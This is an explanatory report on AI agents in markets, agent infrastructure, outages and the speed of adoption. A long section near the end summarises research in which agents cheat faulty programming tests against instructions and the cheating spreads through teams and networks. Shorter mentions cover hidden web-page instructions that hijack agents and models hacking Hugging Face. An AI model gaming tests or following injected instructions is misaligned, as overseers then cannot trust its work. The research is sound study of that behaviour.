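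Some people also like running errands. In slides for their paper, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) mention the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's essay on going out to buy envelopes.

Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first in markets such as housing and job search, where they already pay human agents or rely on large platforms. In these markets, someone who buys once in ten years also faces professionals who deal every day.

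So far, people use agents much more for searching than for buying. NEPM reports that agents' traffic to retailers grew 47% on Black Friday 2026, compared with 28% for human shoppers. But in a survey cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. The same article gives a forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online purchases from start to finish in 2026, roughly 0.1% of the country's online retail sales.

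### Whose agent it is

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user across many sites, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shop's agent works smoothly and can use the shop's data, but it may favour the shop's preferred products and won't suggest going elsewhere. A bring-your-own agent can compare shops, provided they give it access.

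Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, from its retail site on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

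Amazon also has a commercial motive, since it offers its own shopping agents and earns advertising revenue from people who browse its site. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reports that United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have also banned outside agents from making transactions. The economist Neale Mahoney told CBS that companies block agents because agents make it harder to increase revenue. He co-wrote a report estimating that routine hassles such as cancelling subscriptions cost Americans $165 billion a year, some of which is income for the companies involved.

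Even a bring-your-own agent comes from a company with its own interests. Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, offers a free version of Muse. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, think advertising may well pay for many agents. A user who gives an agent access to an inbox and bank details to save money therefore has to trust the supplier not to sell influence over the agent's choices.

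### Buying a car

CarEdge, a US service, sells an agent that negotiates with car dealers. WTOP News' *Need help buying a car?* (2025) and KGTV's *AI car-buying service CarEdge helps shoppers save money, skip dealership pressure* describe how it works. The table compares using the agent with buying a car unaided.

| Step | Buyer alone | Buyer with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a fair price | Evenings spent on listings and reviews | Minutes to enter the car and target price; the service estimates a total with taxes and fees |
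| Asking for quotes | One dealer at a time, during opening hours | The agent emails, texts and phones dealers from its own address and number |
| Waiting for dealers to answer | Hours or days | Hours or days |
| Haggling | Calls and visits, under pressure to sign | The agent replies, and the buyer follows the conversation on a dashboard |
| Signing | At the dealership | At the dealership |

The founder says the price typically drops by about $1,500 in about three days, though a deal can take from a few hours to a week. He says customers otherwise spend more than 20 hours at the dealership. Nobody has compared his customers with similar buyers who negotiated for themselves.

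An agent cuts a car buyer's work on quotes and haggling from days to minutes, but the purchase still takes days because the dealers are people. If dealers also used agents, the two sides could settle a price in minutes. Nearly all the remaining time would then go to the test drive, loan approval and paperwork.

### Experiments with agents on both sides

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained on Slack without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the employee already had, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

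Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage.

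*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weak buying agents paid up to 2% more and weak selling agents earned 7% to 14% less. Some buying agents revealed their budget and then agreed to pay more than the list price. The weak models, such as GPT-3.5, were already old, and newer models make fewer such mistakes.

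In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine newer models in 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and price of a supply contract. The buyer knew how well the product was likely to sell, and the seller didn't. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain, before counting the cost of delay. The weakest group of models accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

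But a stronger model didn't always get the larger share. When two copies of a model negotiated, the buyer got 70% of the gain on average with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller against other companies' models.

The patience written into the agents' instructions mattered most, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in the split. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to haggle aggressively made no significant difference. The findings are compatible, because Liang and Xu gave both sides a number for the cost of waiting, while Anthropic's employees mostly chose how their agents would speak. Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone can choose how stubborn their agent is, both sides may choose agents stubborn enough to waste much of the potential gain.

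Agents may also be too willing to settle. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated business for a year, and only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on a scale where accepting the opening quote scores 0.50 and lower prices score higher.

Choosing among many sellers proved harder for agents than bargaining with one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as live music, at the lowest price, and the agents had to ask the businesses for details. Some models came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best matches. When the agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit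 by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did. These were 2025 models, but if later models do the same, businesses will have a strong reason to let agents answer customers before any employee has read the request.

### Crowded markets and harder comparisons

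A car buyer who used to call three dealers can have an agent contact thirty, but still buys one car. If everyone does this, dealers answer ten times as many enquiries for each sale.

The same problem affects hiring. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and send ten applications each, so each employer reads 100. If agents let everyone send 100 applications, each employer has 1,000 to read, and still only 100 people get jobs. Anyone who keeps sending ten is less likely to get a job than the others, so nobody can safely hold back alone. *Employers Are Buried in A.I.-Generated Résumés*, a New York Times article from June 2025, reported that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier. AI probably wasn't the only cause of the increase.

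Employers also learn less from applications when AI makes them easy to write. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on Freelancer.com. Before language models, a carefully tailored letter was a sign that the applicant would do the job well, but afterwards it no longer was. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if letters gave employers no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

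One remedy is to charge for requests. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for posts and listings, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge agents for access. CarEdge's $50 fee has a similar effect because it shows dealers that the customer is serious.

Another remedy is to replace mass applications with ranked lists. In the deferred acceptance method, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each applicant applies to their first choice. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have room for and reject the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until every applicant has a place or has run out of choices. In the final result, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Everyone has to rank their options, which is too much work with thousands of jobs, but agents could draw up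 the rankings from a conversation. No such system is in general use for agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that technical standards now cover how an agent reaches a service, pays and proves its identity, but not who gets something that many agents want.

The internet made it easier to find and compare prices, but it largely failed to push every shop towards the same low price, as many economists had predicted it would. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison showed one reason in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009). Sellers of computer memory on a price-comparison site advertised a cheap, inferior product and then steered customers to a more expensive one.

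Agents should be better than people at spotting such tricks, but sellers are already adapting. Digiday cites a survey in which 39% of senior marketing leaders said they had tailored product information, prices or offers to machines and agents. This may help them sell to agents, because *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different models, shown the same products, bought them in very different proportions.

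Quick reactions can also keep prices up. If a petrol station's rivals match a price cut within minutes, the cut wins few customers, so the station has little reason to make it. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German petrol stations that this happens in practice.

### Smaller firms or larger ones

Cheaper negotiation has already led Walmart to bargain with suppliers it used to ignore. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that about a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring people to bargain with them would have cost more than it gained. Walmart then had a chatbot negotiate with 100 of them. ProcureCon Supply Chain reports that 64% reached an agreement, after 11 days on average.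 Walmart saved 1.5% and won an average of 35 more days to pay. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that the chatbot has since handled 2,000 suppliers at once and that about three quarters of suppliers preferred it to a person.

Individuals and small firms could gain more than large companies, because they can't spread the cost of a purchasing or legal department over thousands of contracts. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that customers used to buy a complete package, such as accounting software with support, because combining separate services was too much trouble. An agent can combine them, so a one-person firm could buy bookkeeping, delivery and contract review from whichever providers are cheapest that month.

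Some work will stay inside companies anyway. *The Headless Firm* (2026) points to tasks that depend on shared records, need close oversight or are expensive to move to another supplier. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that a company may have to defend work it bought from a supplier, and that the supplier may own the evidence it needs. If an outside agent gets a tax return wrong, the company that filed it is still responsible to the tax office.

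Coase's argument can also predict larger firms, because agents may reduce the cost of management too. Agents share knowledge faster than people do, and they may need less supervision because their designers can try to remove any tendency to shirk, as Hadfield and Koh note. The invented figures below show how the cheaper way to get a month's bookkeeping done could switch twice.

| Case | In-house: work + management | Bought: price + transaction costs | Cheaper |
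|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | $1,000 + $400 = $1,400 | $900 + $700 = $1,600 | In-house |
| Agents cut transaction costs | $1,000 + $400 = $1,400 | $900 + $200 = $1,100 | Bought |
| Agents cut management costs too | $1,000 + $50 = $1,050 | $900 + $200 = $1,100 | In-house |

The change may be abrupt. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which a fall in firms' internal costs suddenly turns an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms active in many industries.

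Computers are the nearest precedent, since they also made trading and management cheaper. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US industries that invested in computers tended to have smaller firms two or three years later. Over a longer period, from 1982 to 2012, sales became more concentrated in the largest firms in most of the US industries that David Autor and colleagues studied in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020).

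## How agents become infrastructure

A technology becomes infrastructure when many activities depend on it, its users stop noticing it, and its failure stops those activities. Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder's *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996) describes these properties and adds that the same system can be infrastructure for one person and not for another. A cook treats the water supply as part of making dinner, while a city planner treats it as a problem to work on. Dependence on agents is similarly uneven, since some programmers can hardly work without them and most people have never used one.

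### How much rests on agents so far

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Most of them use it to chat. ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office work and programming, had a little over 35 million weekly users, about 3% as many, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026).

Personal agents are newer still. Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September. On 21 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That is between 2% and 3% of the two countries' population, and some of those people will have tried it only once. OpenAI launched its competing agents, called Dots, three weeks after Muse. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026) says that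 each has its own computer and browser in a data centre, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. Dots were first available on a plan costing $100 a month, and on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents this change as part of OpenAI's contest with Meta.

Agents' share of web traffic is hard to establish. The security company Imperva estimated in its *2025 Bad Bot Report* that bots of all kinds produced 51% of traffic in 2024, but that figure includes search engine crawlers, price scrapers and fraud bots. Cloudflare's review of 2025 attributed about 4% of requests for web pages to AI bots, most of which were collecting text to train models. Visits by an AI acting for a particular user were a small part of the total but grew more than 15-fold during the year.

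Agents have gone further in programming. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (February 2026) that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the public changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The estimate is old, and it leaves out all other agents and private code.

People still notice their agents, which counts against calling them infrastructure. Muse users choose its name and avatar, and both Muse and Dots ask for approval before doing anything consequential, whereas nobody has to approve each use of electricity. Agents are easier to overlook inside other products. Someone who writes software with the coding tool Cursor may rarely think about which company's model it is using until that company's service fails.

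### One request, layer by layer

Agents also need infrastructure of their own. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with the world. The paper compares it to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer whoever is driving, whereas driving lessons change the drivers. This infrastructure would trace agents' actions to whoever is responsible, shape their interactions with others, and detect and repair harm.

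Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a hotel in Porto. The hotel may first want to know that a real person is behind the request. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding, which means checking who somebody is and linking that identity to the agent. The identity needn't be public. Other drivers learn very little from a car's number plate, but the police can use it to find the owner. Businesses can already buy identity services, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID, for the agents they run. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists several of these products and concludes that they leave a legal gap, because they don't settle who is responsible for what an agent does.

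The agent then needs to see the woman's calendar. With OAuth, a standard much older than today's agents, she signs in to the calendar service herself, and the service issues a token that gives the agent only the access she has allowed. She might let it read her appointments but not change them, and Muse's permission system also separates the two. Chan and colleagues point out that a token works with only one service. If the agent starts five helpers and one of them floods hotels with false bookings, the token can't link that helper to the agent that created it. An ID that every service recognised could make the link, but thieves could steal IDs, and a leaked log of their use would help attackers choose whom to target.

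The agent could look for rooms by clicking through web pages made for people, but that can be slow, and a page may contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, the booking site can instead publish a list of functions, such as searching for a room or holding one, and the information each requires. The model chooses a function and fills in the dates. A common standard also saves a lot of programming. Connecting ten agents to 1,000 services one pair at a time takes 10,000 connectors, but if everyone adopts the same standard, each agent and each service needs only one, for a total of 1,010.

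The hotel may have an agent too. The two agents could communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google started and the Linux Foundation released as version 1.0 in March 2026. The hotel's agent publishes a description of what it can do. The woman's agent sends it a task, such as arranging a late arrival and a cot, and gets updates until the task is finished.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025) lets agents pay on a user's behalf through mandates, statements that the user signs cryptographically so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. A mandate might allow one hotel booking in Porto for up to €300. The payment company can compare the hotel's bill with the mandate, and if the user later disputes the charge, there is a record of what they authorised.

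Chan and colleagues describe an oversight layer that can stop an agent before it pays for a booking and check with the user. If the agent still books the wrong dates, the user needs a rollback, which in this case is an ordinary cancellation. Both tools help even if only a few companies adopt them, whereas an ID or a communication protocol is useless until the other party recognises it.

Certification is harder to get right. The hotel's guests might like proof that its agent deletes passport details after use, but nobody can yet verify many such properties, and certifiers can be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals to websites. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

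Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents, so that a service under attack could shut agents out while people carried on using it. Attacks by agents are now a practical concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Chan and colleagues thought services should create these channels early, because agents have less reason to use them once they can manage the ones built for people. Amazon's complaint that Muse shopped on its site without identifying itself suggests that services have already lost some of the time they had to do this.

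### How dependence forms

Common standards make it easy to start using agents, but stopping gets harder with time, at first because of habit. When Claude failed briefly on 24 February 2026, the start-up founder Yuchen Jin joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, then realised that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* collects similar remarks from users, some of whom compared Claude to electricity. One programmer felt they were forgetting how to code, but also learning to plan and design better.

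Medicine offers better evidence that skills fade when people rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so some other change may have caused the drop.

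Newcomers may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those who didn't.

A firm could guard against an agent outage by keeping people who can step in, but much of the saving comes from not keeping them. For example, an insurer that used to need 50 clerks to handle 1,000 claims a day might now use ten clerks and some agents. If the agents stop, the ten clerks can handle only 200 claims a day, so a three-day outage leaves 2,400 waiting. If the office can then process 1,100 a day, 100 more than arrive, it needs another 24 days to catch up.

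Keeping the other 40 clerks in reserve might cost the insurer $2 million a year. If a day without agents costs it $100,000, and it has three or four such days a year, going without the reserve costs at most $400,000 a year, so it will sensibly let the clerks go. A more reliable service makes a reserve even harder to justify, so dependence tends to grow as agents improve.

After a few years the old process may no longer exist, because the insurer will have rewritten its forms and files for agents and the clerks who knew how to handle unusual cases will have retired. Software already has a version of this problem. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built a product without writing any of its code by hand, so engineers maintaining it without agents would first have to learn a large program that none of them wrote. Switching to another company's agent is much easier than going back to manual work, especially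 if both companies support the same standards, but the firm would be just as dependent on agents.

Dependence is also likely to be uneven. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue that people with fewer alternatives will rely on agents more heavily and so be more exposed to poor quality and interruptions. A wealthy person whose agent fails during a benefits appeal or a tax dispute can phone a lawyer. Sharp and colleagues don't consider dependence inevitable, since developers could design agents that explain their reasoning and teach users to do more for themselves. Companies may not want to sell such agents, however.

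### When the service stops

Claude had several more outages in 2026. During one on a Sunday night in August, 41% of the complaints on Downdetector, a site where people report faults, were about Claude Code and 31% were about the chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude down*. One user predicted that people who had left agents running would find their work undone in the morning. People using a chatbot notice a failure at once and can do something else, but people who leave an agent running may not notice until they check on it.

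Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) describes an outage on 29 September that began with errors at 14:00 UTC. Engineers had these under control by 14:36, but by then a second fault was preventing many people from signing in, starting new chats or opening Claude Code sessions. Anthropic asked anyone still signed in not to sign out, and most services were back by 14:59. For those 23 minutes, the model was mostly working again but many customers couldn't reach it, because access also depends on the systems that check identity.

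The largest disruption came on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, all failed on the same morning. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reports that ChatGPT drew more than 340,000 complaints on Downdetector, its most in over a year. Cursor also failed and blamed the problems at Grok and Claude. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester concludes in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* that AI is becoming "operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on" and advises businesses to prepare fallbacks.

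Complaint counts show that many people noticed the outage, but they show little about what it disrupted. By comparison, on 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The accounts of 3 September mainly describe interrupted chats and programming, and the services recovered within hours. On this evidence, agents are already infrastructure for many programmers and some offices, but an outage would disrupt society as widely as the CrowdStrike failure only if hospitals, airlines and banks depended on agents much more than they seem to now.

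### Why failures coincide

SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to its data centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected, without naming them. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Claude's errors began at about the same time as Grok's, around 6:30 in the morning Pacific time. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem but didn't say whose. A shared data centre is the most likely explanation for two rivals failing within minutes of each other, though Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause.

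A shared supplier matters even if it is no less reliable than separate ones. Suppose each of 100 firms loses its agents on 1% of days.

| | Each firm fails independently | All rely on one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms without agents on a given day | 1 | 1 |
| Days when at least one firm is without agents | 63% | 1% |
| Days when ten or more are | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Days when all 100 are | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

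Each firm has outages on three or four days a year whether or not it shares a provider with other firms, so it has no reason to mind sharing. Its customers do have a reason, because brokers can send urgent business to another insurer when one stops, but they have nowhere to send it when every insurer stops at once.

A second provider helps a great deal if its failures are unrelated to the first's. If two providers each fail on 1% of days, independently of each other, they fail together on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. If half of each provider's failures come from a data centre they share, they fail together on about 0.5% of days, 50 times as often. A customer can't easily tell which case applies. Dai complains about this and asks providers to disclose what their services run on.

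Backups can also fail because everyone turns to them at once. If two providers of equal capacity each run at 70% and one fails, demand on the other rises to 140% of its capacity. Some users suspected that ChatGPT was overloaded this way on 3 September, when people who had lost Claude and Grok switched to it. OpenAI says its problem began at 7:43, more than an hour after the others, which fits that explanation. But the company attributes the problem to a routing error, which may have been unrelated to the extra traffic.

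Shared models can also make the same mistake everywhere while the service is running normally. If one model misreads a new tax rule, every firm that uses it makes the same error on its return. Such an error can go on for months because it is less obvious than an outage. Switching to a rival model offers only partial protection. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

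### Chain reactions

Automated systems can also cause trouble by reacting to one another, even when none of them is broken. On 6 May 2010, when US share prices had already fallen about 4%, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and sold them to each other within seconds. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This reselling increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

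A simplified version of the loop shows when it gets out of control. Let *S* be the program's sales in one minute, *B* the volume of unrelated trading, and *k* the number of times each contract it sells changes hands again within that minute. The program's sales in the next minute are

S_next = 0.09 × (B + (1 + k) × S)

With five resales per contract, sales settle at about twice the level they would reach with none. With more than about ten, they keep growing every minute.

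Share indices fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. Many firms' programs then stopped trading, and with so few buyers left, some shares changed hands for a cent. The Chicago exchange's automatic brake halted the futures market for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. By three o'clock most shares were back near their earlier prices. The selling program was only one cause. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he never meant to execute.

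The same kind of loop could form outside finance. If thousands of purchasing agents read a rumour about a shortage and order extra stock, each agent's order looks to the others like evidence of a shortage. People would have more time to step in, because language-model agents take minutes where trading programs take milliseconds. However, few markets for ordinary goods have an automatic brake like Chicago's.

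The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed strategies, so *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) would describe such a market as a society of trading firms, not of agents. The paper defines an agent society as a large population of agents that pursue their own or their users' goals, make their own decisions, operate under shared rules, and interact repeatedly. It argues that no existing system fully meets this definition. Agents that serve different users across the open internet lack common rules, and a team of agents writing one program has only one goal. But agents can influence each other without forming a society, and agents that make decisions can spread more than orders and prices.

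Cheating, for example, spreads easily. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the test, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the answer the faulty test required, which the instructions forbade.

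When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

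Catching the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172, yet 34% of the agents who saw them went on to cheat. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, since they copied the same cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted". They may also learn how to cheat from the record. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, and a teammate's cheat showed them working code that did. The results for rejected cheats suggest that both explanations play a part.

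Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may behave differently. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The experiments don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

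To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% over the same period. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been officially approved. In the team experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record listed it as accepted.

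In some conditions, cheating carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

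## What holds the pace back

A firm can start using an agent in an afternoon, but it may need years to change its jobs, contracts and buildings enough to benefit much. The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is based on that difference. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform most work, but over decades.

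### Four steps with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and organisations, habits and laws gradually change to fit them. The table follows slides from a talk Narayanan gave at the World Bank, in which he calls the last two steps early adoption and adaptation.

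| Step | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably | Trials of how much the product helps |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
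| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

Faster invention does little to speed up adoption. Even if laboratories released a better model every month, a hospital would still need to test each one on its own patients, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

Adoption is slowest where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They argue that the main reason is safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests, partly because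 its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers needed experience on real roads to improve them, and safety limited how many cars they could test at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in most valuable work that nobody can simulate well.

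Even where nothing dangerous is involved, agents often speed up a step that wasn't causing the delay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that earlier software has already made many routine steps fast, so the remaining delays usually come from regulation or another outside constraint. US air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the harm the delay causes.

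Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of a slow path depends partly on choices they recommend, such as keeping strict rules for high-stakes uses. If governments relaxed those rules, AI could spread faster without proving the theory wrong.

### The electric factory

Their historical model is the nineteenth-century factory. One large steam engine turned a central shaft, and belts carried its power to every machine. Long shafts wasted energy, so owners kept machines close to the engine by stacking them over several storeys, in buildings strong enough to hold up the shafts. If one gear broke, the whole factory could stop.

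The first owners to install electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. This was sensible because the building was already there and the machines still worked, but it saved little. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and stop one for repairs while the others ran. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, buildings could also become lighter and airier because they no longer had to carry heavy steel shafts.

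US factories took about four decades to switch to electric power. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines in 1899 and took roughly another 20 years to reach half, according to Fat Tail Daily's *Mind the Gap* (2026). Their share was about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, according to Devine (1983). In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) adapts a 1987 joke about computers by the economist Robert Solow, remarking that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an IMF article (2025), found that the gains from steam also came late, only after 1830, half a century after James Watt's improved engines went on sale.

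An obvious weakness of the comparison is that electricity needed power stations, wires and eventually new buildings, whereas an agent reaches anyone with a computer as soon as a company releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think it removes only one delay, and not the longest. Factory owners in 1900 could buy motors long before they had worked out what to do with them. A second weakness, which is harder to answer, is that an agent, unlike a motor, can help redesign the workplace where it is used.

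### The boldest adopters

That second difference is central to the reply from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but that the boldest users set the pace. It gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update in July 2025. Grok's owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

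The AI Futures Project also thinks that AI makes its own adoption easier. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s needed meetings, a contract and training sessions. A doctor can now ask a chatbot whether a treatment plan is missing anything, without the hospital knowing. More capable systems could help organisations retrain staff, deal with paperwork and persuade officials to cut red tape.

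The group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that AI needed two decades of road testing because it learned inefficiently from experience, and that better systems could learn from fewer miles.

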